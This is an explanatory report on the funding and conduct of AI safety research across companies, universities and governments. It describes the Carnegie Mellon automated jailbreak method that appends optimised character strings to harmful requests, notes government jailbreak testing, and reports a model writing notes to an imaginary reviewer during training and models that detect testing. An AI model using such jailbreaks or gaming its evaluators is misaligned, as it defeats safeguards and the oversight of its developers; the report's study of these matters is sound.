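The companies reasonably reply to some of this that safety research works best beside the people who build the models. When Leike resigned, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, answered that the company needed "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". OpenAI moved the team's members into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some sense in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt that safety would get enough priority there. Anthropic makes the same case for a research team that works closely with the staff who run its safeguards. The team expects to learn quickly whether its methods work and to get practice using them on real products.

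Anthropic's own record supports the argument. Its staff could catch Mythos Preview writing to an imaginary reviewer because they were watching the training run, and they could roll the run back because they worked for the company that controlled it. An independent laboratory with ten times the money would have needed Anthropic's permission to do either.

A safety team inside a company can see a problem early, but it also needs someone senior enough to stop the work while the team fixes it, as Anthropic did for a month in April. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's safety team could not get enough processors, even though it was in the same company as the people who had them. According to Kahn's sources, when Sutskever left, the team lost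 the only member with enough influence to argue for its share.

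## What do universities contribute, and what holds them back?

Universities train most of the people who do AI safety research. Their staff can spend years on a theory, or publish a finding that embarrasses a company. Several methods that companies now use came out of university laboratories, and academics probably wrote most of the papers in the recent boom in safety research at the big AI conferences. Universities are short of computing power, access to the newest models, records of how people use those models, and money to pay salaries that would keep good researchers from leaving. American academics are also losing public money, one of the few sources of support that neither the AI companies nor a couple of rich donors control.

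### Three university findings that companies used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally needs a second model that learns what people prefer. In May 2023 Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford showed that developers can do without it. Their method, direct preference optimization, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, one that a person chose and one that the person rejected. The training makes this quantity as small as possible:

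*loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen) ÷ p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) ÷ p₀(rejected)) ] )*

Here p is the probability that the model gives a particular answer, and p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training gives it. σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to the copy. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely than the copy to give the chosen answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

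The Stanford group tested this method on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. About a year later Meta was using it to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. OpenAI added it to its service for customizing models at the end of 2024. Like the older method, it makes the product better as well as safer.

The second example is an attack. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published an automatic way to find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Their program adds a string of characters to a harmful request and uses the model's internals to estimate which small changes to the string would make a compliant answer more likely. It tries a batch of these changes, keeps the best and repeats. They needed open models for this, but the resulting gibberish also worked on most harmful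 requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose internals they could not see, and on about 2 per cent of those to Anthropic's Claude 2.

Zou and two of his co-authors, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, later founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers. Anthropic has published results from Gray Swan's attacks alongside new Claude models. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee.

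Academics also influence companies by criticizing them in public. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, tested three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph. IBM's system was wrong about 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions, and a second audit found that IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had halved and Microsoft's had dropped from 21 per cent to 1.5 per cent. The second audit also tested Amazon's system, which the first had not included, and found it was wrong about 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. This difference is fairly good evidence that public criticism prompted the other companies' improvements.

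### Safety papers at the big conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers accepted in 2020, 34 (0.5 per cent) were about safety. By 2025 the number had risen to 1,282 (6.4 per cent). The steep rise began between 2023 and 2024, when the number went from 160 to 580.

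Four of the conferences cover machine learning (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sorted the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. It kept unclear cases as safety or ethics. Another version of the model then rechecked those papers with longer instructions and removed any for which safety or ethics was only a minor topic, which cut the safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

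A Google model repeated the second step on a sample of papers, and its results matched those of DeepSeek's model for 85 per cent of them, though much of that agreement could have been due to chance. One of the researchers then judged the 34 disagreements by hand and sided with DeepSeek's model in 29.

The totals depend heavily on how safety is defined. Here it means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, used a broader definition that includes the robustness of ordinary models. Some of the papers they classed as safety also appear in the newer study, but only 27 per cent of those were labelled safety in its first round.

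Silva and Oduro do not break the papers down by affiliation, so their count cannot show how much of the growth came from universities. A parallel count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, goes part of the way. It found 2,328 safety papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR since 2019, and a share of 8.3 per cent at the two of these conferences that had taken place in 2026. (It also used a DeepSeek model on titles and abstracts, so the similar trend is not fully independent confirmation.)

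Its compilers searched the full texts for a list of safety organizations and funders. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could search, 150 had a connection to an organization or funder on the list. Most of the other authors probably work at universities, but the search does not distinguish universities from unlisted companies, and it missed roughly a tenth of the affiliations it was meant to find.

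The boom has been uneven across topics. Interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training make up 72 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count. Only 28 papers are mainly about scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, or ways to control a model that may be working against its developer. Fewer than one in a hundred of the safety papers use evidence from a system in everyday use. Lack of access probably explains part of this, because anyone can look for jailbreaks in a free model. But the count leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of the work on dangerous capabilities appears.

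Agent foundations, the most theoretical area in the count, has hardly grown, even though universities are supposed to be good at theory because academics don't have to ship products. It had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, while its share of safety papers fell from 17.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent because the rest of the field grew much faster.

Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with whose harm counts as a safety problem. They found that 11 per cent of safety papers mention harm to people, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Only eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. They acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, which classify most work on bias as ethics. But they also found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English, and these papers too presented the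 harm as an ethics problem. Someone who read only the safety literature would therefore miss a fault in the safety tools. Finding such faults takes some knowledge of linguistics, sociology and machine learning, and universities have departments in all three.

### Computing power

A 2024 survey by Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University covered 50 researchers at 35 institutions. Most could use one to eight high-end processors at a time, which is enough to study a small model or adjust a medium-sized one, but not to train anything close to a commercial chatbot.

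The main American remedy is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives academics computing time, data and models from federal agencies and private partners. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, started it as a pilot in January 2024. After two and a half years, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with these resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Safety researchers are only some of those 900, which also include teachers and scientists who use AI in other fields.

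The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making it permanent, as Government Executive (2026) reports. In September NSF gave the San Diego centre $35 million over five years to run it. In 2023 a federal task force recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The $35 million will pay for coordination, a single website, training and user support. It will not pay for research or new hardware, according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a grant listing. NAIRR therefore still depends on machines that others own, including those of its partners Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. Academics may hesitate to criticize a company that supplies their processors.

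### Access to models and usage data

More processors would not give academics access to the internal workings of a closed model. A paying customer can send text to a commercial chatbot and read its replies, but cannot see the intermediate numbers that interpretability researchers study. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, solve this only for people with enough hardware. Storing 405 billion parameters at two bytes each takes about 810 gigabytes of memory, and a typical server with eight 80-gigabyte processors has 640.

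One solution is for researchers to share a single copy of a model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with $9 million from NSF, keeps large open models loaded on shared machines. A researcher uses a laptop to write a short program specifying which internal values to read or change. The service runs the program while the model runs and sends back the results, so several people can experiment on the same copy. This works well for open models, but academics still cannot examine the internal values of the closed models that most customers use.

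NSF is also helping to pay for new open models. According to NSF, it contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The institute has published the training data and code for its earlier models along with the models themselves. Outsiders can use these to trace a fault back to the examples that caused it, which they could not do with the parameters alone.

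Usage data is harder to share because it contains private conversations. Researchers at Cornell and the Allen Institute collected about a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their chats published. But people who know that strangers will read their messages are unlikely to write what they would in private.

Academics can also get access by working with company researchers. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) looked at 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023 and found that 1,919 had authors from both universities and companies, usually with academics in the lead. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares the number of mixed papers with the number expected if authors teamed up at random. In a typical month, the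 actual number was between 23 and 37 per cent of the expected one. The study shows that collaboration has not kept pace with the growth in AI papers, though random teams are a strange standard because people mostly write papers with colleagues at their own institution.

### Testing without permission

Some faults in a commercial model appear only when someone attacks it, which its terms of service may forbid. The company can close the account of a researcher who tries. American researchers also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a section of copyright law that prohibits getting around technical locks.

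In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. A company can still sue, and it is unclear whether "security research" includes checking whether a chatbot gives worse advice to some groups than to others.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the usual rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, a university or another independent body could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal afterwards. More than 300 people signed an open letter in support.

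Later that year the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt AI testing from the rule on technical locks. Its main reason was that the obstacles came from the companies' terms of service, not copyright law. This strengthens Longpre's argument, because a company can rewrite its terms without waiting for Congress. The Copyright Office considers new exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027. It is hard to know how much research the legal risk has prevented, because researchers who drop a plan on a lawyer's advice seldom publish anything about it.

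### Pay and the move to industry

An NSF graduate fellowship pays a doctoral student $37,000 a year. Anthropic's fellowship for people starting out in safety research lasts only a few months but has paid $3,850 a week, a rate of about $200,000 a year, plus a computing budget. Experienced researchers can earn far more at a frontier company. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 71 per cent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2022, up from 41 per cent in 2011.

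These moves can have some benefits for safety. Eric Mitchell, who led the paper on direct preference optimization with two colleagues, later joined OpenAI, where he could work on models far larger than any at Stanford. But each time an established researcher leaves, universities lose a teacher and the public may lose a critic.

Some training has also moved outside universities. In the count of papers at the three machine learning conferences, MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, was credited with leading 48 safety papers, the most of any organization. Mila, a research institute with close ties to Montreal's universities, came second with 46. Part of their lead over companies comes from the counting rules, which credit a company only when its own staff lead a paper but are looser for other organizations.

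### What happened to NSF's money for trustworthy AI

Public grants could keep some of these people in universities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated how much of NSF's AI funding went to "trustworthy AI" in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched grants from NSF's computing directorate for AI keywords, found about 1,000 a year, and sorted a random sample of 100 from each year by hand.

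About 10 to 15 per cent of the AI funding went to trustworthy AI, with no clear trend. Robustness got about 6 per cent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 per cent each. Privacy grew from under 1 per cent to 5 or 6 per cent. The smaller figures are uncertain, because a 2 per cent share of a sample this size could come from one or two grants. Programmes specifically for trustworthy AI received only about $20 million a year, out of the nearly $800 million NSF spent on AI research and development.

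One of these programmes, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, was close to AI safety in the sense used here. It asked researchers to build systems whose safety they could support with rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. NSF ran it with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, another Tuna and Moskovitz foundation, and announced an initial $10.9 million in grants. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set a final deadline of January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. NSF can still support similar projects through its general grants, and it is planning a forum called AI Forge with the defence research agency DARPA to fund university-led work, according to Granted AI, a company that helps people find grants. It is therefore unclear whether the share going to trustworthy AI has held up since 2022.

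NSF's total funding has become much less secure. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, more than twice what the Trump administration had asked for. But *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF was more than $1 billion behind in awarding grants nine days before the fiscal year ended. According to a Nature analysis reported in Galileo's *Trump taglia i finanziamenti alla ricerca di base*, NSF was heading for its fewest new grants in four decades. NSF was apparently holding back about $1 billion for a White House initiative on advanced materials and AI. Some of that money could therefore return to AI researchers, but nothing suggests that it is meant for safety.

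The administration has asked for about $4 billion for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 2027. Under that plan, the computing directorate's budget would fall by 63 per cent and AI funding by 32 per cent, and NSF would award 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025 (Zhang, *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF*, 2026). The success rate for applications would fall from 19 to 8 per cent, and the number of graduate fellowships would halve (Harvard University, *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request*, 2026).

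Congress rejected a nearly identical request a year earlier, and a House subcommittee has proposed $7 billion this time, according to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026). A cut of more than half therefore looks unlikely. But even the subcommittee's figure is 20 per cent below the 2026 budget, and the delays of 2026 suggest that laboratories may not receive the money on time even if Congress approves it.

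### Does research on small models still matter?

Even with more money, most academics would still work on models much smaller or older than the ones companies sell. A sceptic could say their results are out of date before publication.

Methods have a better record of carrying over from small models to large ones. Direct preference optimization was used on models with 6 billion parameters and later on one almost 70 times larger. Anthropic itself used small, free models for its experiment with automated safety researchers. A university group can also afford to repeat a training run 20 times on such models to see whether a result was luck, which would be absurdly expensive with a frontier model.

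The Carnegie Mellon attack had more mixed results, carrying over well to GPT-3.5 but badly to Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested this was because one of the open models they used had been trained on ChatGPT conversations, so it may have shared some of ChatGPT's weaknesses. Success on one commercial model was therefore a poor predictor of success on another.

The sceptic is mostly right about measurements. Researchers can't infer much about how often the latest model deceives people from how often a small one does, and a small model may be incapable of the behaviour that matters. Nobody could have learned from an old open model that Mythos Preview would write notes to an imaginary reviewer. A defence can also fail against a model that can detect when someone is testing it.

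Academics can get some evidence of whether an effect depends on model size by repeating an experiment on open models of several sizes. If the effect holds from 1 billion parameters to 405 billion, a company has good reason to check for it in its own model. If it fades as the models get larger, the academics have saved others the cost of a much larger experiment.

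## What do governments fund and carry out themselves?

Governments employ AI safety researchers in state institutes, pay outside teams, and supply shared computers for research. Britain has one of the best-funded state institutes, with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. A government can use military and intelligence secrets in its tests and, unlike an AI company, has no chatbot to sell. But it pays researchers less than a company does, and a new minister or president can redirect the work within months.

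### The UK AI Security Institute

The British institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Much of its work is testing the newest models, often before release. Companies give it access voluntarily, because no British law requires it.

In a typical test, staff first measure what the model can do, for example by asking it to break into a simulated computer network or correct a faulty laboratory procedure. They then attack its safeguards to see whether a determined user could get dangerous help from it. The company hears about the faults first, so it has a chance to fix them before release.

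In December 2025 the institute pooled its results for more than 30 models in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models completed under 9 per cent of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half by 2025. The testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works on a range of harmful requests, for every system they attacked, but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to find such a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A company could not easily have made these comparisons, because it has privileged access only to its own models.

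The institute also studies how AI affects ordinary people. Its staff worked with Oxford and other universities on an experiment in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Few universities could afford that many participants. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained specifically to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when instructed to use a particular strategy. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

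The institute spends some of its money on outside researchers, partly through the Alignment Project. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests.

### The American centre

The American centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though its main role stayed largely the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name probably follows from an executive order of late September 2026. The order directs federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according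 to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's official tasks, starting with guidelines and voluntary standards for security. The centre also tests commercial models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It compares American systems with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for backdoors, which are hidden features that let an outsider take control. As in Britain, testing is voluntary for developers.

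Published figures for the centre's budget differ. Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research in the 2026 fiscal year and "up to" $10 million on the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The centre also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, adds half of the loan to the $10 million to get an operating budget of $15 million. The loan covered nothing after the fiscal year ended on 30 September, which would explain why Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published in November, gives the lower figure of $10 million a year.

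The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In October the White House was planning to have three of the centre's senior officials report to two of its own, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The White House gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of, as the reason. Some observers told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Others feared that officials would soften or suppress findings the AI industry disliked.

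In August Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. The centre still publishes other material. NIST lists a guide, issued under the centre's new name, on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI. But such advice can't replace test results, which a hospital or a bank could use to choose between products.

### How IFP arrives at $84 million

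IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP's analysts grouped the tasks into four areas and estimated how many people each would need. They budgeted about $350,000 a year per person, which is the top salary on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, $195,200, multiplied by 1.8 to cover NIST's other running costs.

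| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running the tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, and working with industry and foreign governments | $10.2 million |
| Subtotal | $52 million |
| Support staff, further overheads, outside contracts and computing | Up to $32 million |
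| Total | Up to $84 million |

At $350,000 each, the subtotal would pay for about 150 people. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10 per cent for further overheads, and 18 per cent on top of that for outside contracts and computing:

*total = (technical and policy staff + support staff) × 1.10 × 1.18*

With one support worker for every six others, this comes to about $79 million, reasonably close to IFP's figure.

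The number of staff matters most in the estimate and is the least certain part. IFP got it by talking to members of leading testing organizations and looking at staffing in similar bodies, including the British institute. People who test AI for a living are likely to think governments should do more of it. On the other hand, the estimate allows only about $5 million for computing, which seems low for a centre that would run long tests on every important model.

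IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's effort as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because the federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British government, and four times the British institute's budget is about $350 million.

A smaller version of the centre would cost $26 million by the same method. It could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The administration has asked for $27 million for 2027, of which $16 million is for expansion. It made the request before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how good AI had become at cyberattacks. Congress has to approve the money, which would come out of NIST's research account. The House bill gives that account $725 million, apart from local projects, according to the House Appropriations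 Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce Justice Science and Related Agencies Summary*.

### Safeguarded AI

Governments also fund research by outside teams. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky long-term research, has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It pays teams to find out whether an AI system can come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. David Dalrymple designed the programme, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, joined it as scientific director in 2024.

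Suppose an AI system is going to balance an electricity grid. Engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid, including their uncertainty about demand and breakdowns. They also write down which outcomes are unacceptable, such as a blackout. A powerful AI system then proposes a controller for the grid, along with a proof of a statement like this:

*P(unacceptable outcome | model of the grid, this controller) ≤ ε*

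Here ε is the highest risk that people will accept, perhaps one in a million per year. A small, simple program checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the operator can switch on the new controller. Otherwise, the grid stays on the old one. Nobody has to trust the AI that designed the controller, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

However, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the engineers left out a certain kind of storm, that storm can still cause a blackout even though the proof is valid. One remedy is to watch for readings that should almost never occur according to the model, and to hand control to a simple backup when they appear. That should work better for power stations and factories than for chatbots, because nobody can write equations for how a long conversation affects a lonely teenager.

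ARIA divided the work into three parts: mathematical languages for writing such models and proofs, AI that can help write them, and trials in real industries. It originally planned to give £18 million to a single new organization for the AI part. Companies have had little reason to pay for any of this. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution also supports work on proofs.

### AI Forge

AI Forge is the main new American programme for paying outside researchers. DARPA and NSF sponsor it, working closely with CAISSI. The AI Action Plan had called for such a programme in July 2025. In January 2026 the sponsors held a workshop with eight frontier companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. They used the workshop and other advice to draw up 15 research challenges, which they published on 1 June (DARPA, *AI Forge*, 2026).

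The challenges cover interpretability, control (keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set) and robustness against attack. DARPA's guide for applicants, *AI Forge*, argues that companies neglect the military side of these subjects because it brings no quick profit. That may be true, but in general only control looks neglected of the three, since interpretability and attacks on models are popular topics at the big AI conferences.

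DARPA also asked universities in June to describe what they could offer, and DARPA received nearly 130 responses. Riverside Research, a non-profit, runs the competition, and GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out how each round works:

1. Riverside sends its call for proposals to the universities that have joined the programme's forum.
2. Each university may submit one summary of up to five pages, on one challenge.
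3. A governing council picks some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day".
4. The council chooses the winners, and Riverside negotiates a contract with each university.
5. The teams have 12 months to do the research, and then demonstrate the results to the council.

Only American universities and military academies may apply, and national laboratories can't take part even as partners. A project leader must be an American citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Foreign researchers can join in other roles, but they need official approval before the pitch. This requirement could slow many teams, since more than half of the computer science doctorates in the United States go to students on temporary visas.

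Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge at DARPA, advertised projects of "$750K to $3M or higher" in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. The first round capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, with computing power on top. The only figure for the whole programme is $40 million, over an unstated period, from a Department of War press release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for about 26 projects at the first round's cap, before running costs.

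AI Forge has produced little so far. The first round had closed by late August 2026, when the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. For the second round, the sponsors cut the list of challenges to nine and added a fourth area, assurance, which covers the evidence people need before they rely on an AI system. In late November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* still gave 23 October as the release date for the next schedule and named no winners.

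By then, ten months had passed since the workshop. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to agree its $160 million grant to Resolution. A government has to give every university a fair chance and account for public money, so some delay is reasonable. But the field moves so fast that the sponsors revise the challenges every six months. If a project takes a year to arrange and another to finish, they could easily revise the challenges two or three times before it ends.

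### Prizes and a NIST foundation

Congress has also considered using prizes to pay for this work. Senate bill S. 3336 would combine prize competitions with $10 million in funding. With a prize, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to guess which team will achieve it. But the teams have to find their own money until then, which favours companies and rich universities. Ten million dollars is as much as CAISSI's annual allocation, and it would pay for six AI Forge projects at the first round's cap. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed both chambers by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

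A second bill, the EPIC Act, would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST. IFP favours it as a way to pay for fellowships and partnerships that are hard to run with federal money, but says the centre would still need public money for its core work. Public money is better for that work because the donors could include companies whose models the centre tests.

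### Shared computers

A third way governments help is by buying expensive equipment and letting many researchers use it. Britain's largest example is Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer at the University of Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. It has 5,448 high-end processors, whereas most academics in the Brown University survey could use between one and eight. Researchers apply for time on it, and successful applicants use it for free. A safety group can therefore train a medium-sized model from scratch, or repeat an experiment many times, without asking a company for help.

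In the United States, the University of Texas at Austin will help the San Diego centre run the National AI Research Resource (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). A separate $100 million NSF programme will start with ten regional computing hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). NSF says the programme is meant to speed up scientific discovery with AI. Safety researchers will have to compete with chemists and astronomers for computing time, so very little of the $100 million can count as safety spending.

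NIST is planning a closed environment where researchers can evaluate technology, a smaller project but one closer to safety research. Such an environment can keep test questions secret, which matters because a model that has seen the questions in training will get a score that overstates its ability.

### Canada, the European Union and Asia

Most other governments spend much less than Britain on their institutes. In 2024, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, as part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI. The institute's budget is about US$7 million a year, not far below the American centre's allocation, although Canada has only about an eighth of the United States' population. The institute funds much of its research through CIFAR, an organization that already funded many of Canada's AI researchers.

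Singapore also used an existing body, making the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million, but the money was for research on trustworthy technology in general, including privacy. Japan put its institute inside an existing agency for information technology in February 2024. The institute brings together staff from several ministries and has concentrated on guides to testing.

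The European Union has fewer laboratories of its own for this work but much more legal power. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, reports more than 125 staff, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models for testing, and fine the makers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

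China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025. It is a network of existing universities, state institutes and laboratories, so it has no single budget to compare with Britain's. Chinese law also requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, though the assessment largely concerns political content.

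### Secrets, pay and politics

Britain and the United States have mostly not used their legal authority, which is often cited as the main advantage of government research. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. That agency can buy a car from a dealer without asking the manufacturer. A state institute can likewise test any chatbot on sale. But it needs the company's permission to examine a model before release or look at its internals, though companies in the European Union can no longer simply refuse.

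Governments have a more reliable advantage in their access to secret knowledge. Testing whether a chatbot gives useful advice on nuclear weapons requires knowing which advice is useful, and very few people outside government are allowed to know that. In 2025 the agency that looks after the American nuclear arsenal helped Anthropic build a filter for such conversations, which neither could have built alone. The agency's experts supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to write artificial conversations and train the filter, which classified 96 per cent of conversations correctly in early tests. CAISSI's evaluations are unclassified, so it depends on other agencies for this kind of work.

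Governments don't sell AI products, but they do have an interest in promoting their national industries. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing American dominance of international standards. Recent model assessments that NIST lists cover the Chinese systems DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These assessments may be accurate, but buyers also need to know how American models perform on the same tests.

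Low pay is the most obvious weakness. The federal salary in IFP's estimate, $195,200, is slightly below the annual rate Anthropic has paid newcomers on its fellowship. IFP would use special pay scales for senior researchers, but these still can't match a stake in an AI company. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, which is very high for a civil servant. It has recruited well but has still lost people, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who is now at Resolution. Background checks also slow hiring, and candidates with several offers may not wait.

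Governments also tend to favour research on national security. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", the government said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AI Forge takes its problems from military and intelligence agencies. Some of this research will help everyone, because hospitals also need AI systems that resist attack. But if governments neglect everyday harm as companies do, universities will have to study it almost alone. The British persuasion experiment shows that a security institute can still study everyday harm when its managers want to.

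Political change may do the most damage, because good tests take years to develop and depend on people who know why earlier ones failed. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026 alone. Parliament gave ARIA more protection. By law, ministers cannot dissolve the agency in its first ten years, until 2033, and they have little say over which projects it funds, though they can still cut its budget.

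## Can joint programmes stay independent of the companies that help pay?

A joint programme can take money from AI companies and stay fairly independent if someone else picks the projects and the researchers can publish without asking permission. The Alignment Project, a research fund that the British AI Security Institute runs, largely meets the first condition but sets publication terms separately for each grant. Independence is much harder to keep when researchers need a company's unreleased models as well as its money, because the company then controls what they see. There is good evidence that company-funded studies in medicine favour the company's product, but hardly anyone has checked for a similar bias in AI safety research.

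### The usual terms

Companies support outside safety research in several ways, with different rules about who is in charge. The table gives the usual terms, though contracts vary and few are public.

| Partnership | Who chooses the projects | Who owns the results | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | The body that runs the fund, sometimes with a say for each backer | Usually the researchers | Depends on which backer pays |
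| Company grant | The company | Usually the university or non-profit | Usually nobody |
| Company fellowship | The company's researchers and the fellow | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Loan of compute or model access | The researcher, once the company has approved the application | Usually the researcher | Nobody directly, but the company can end the access |
| Evaluators inside a company | The company and the evaluators, by negotiation | The evaluators write their own conclusions, and the company keeps its data | The company can hold back evidence |

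Direct grants give a company a lot of say over what gets studied. For its 2023 quick grants, OpenAI listed the research areas it wanted and picked the winners itself. Many company grants to universities are legally gifts, so the company can't stop a paper it dislikes, but it can decline to give again.

Fellowships bring researchers closer to the company. Anthropic's fellows work under its researchers on projects that fit the company's priorities, and aim to produce a public paper. They mostly use open models and the same paid service that customers use, so they don't see the company as an employee would. Anthropic also hires from the programme, so a fellow who hopes for a job has a reason not to embarrass the company.

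### How the Alignment Project picks its grants

The institute launched the fund in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By 20 February 2026 more than £27 million was available for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by the institute's parent department, DSIT. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and joined at the same time as Microsoft. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, had been backers from the start. Other backers include Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropic funders and venture capital firms. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000.

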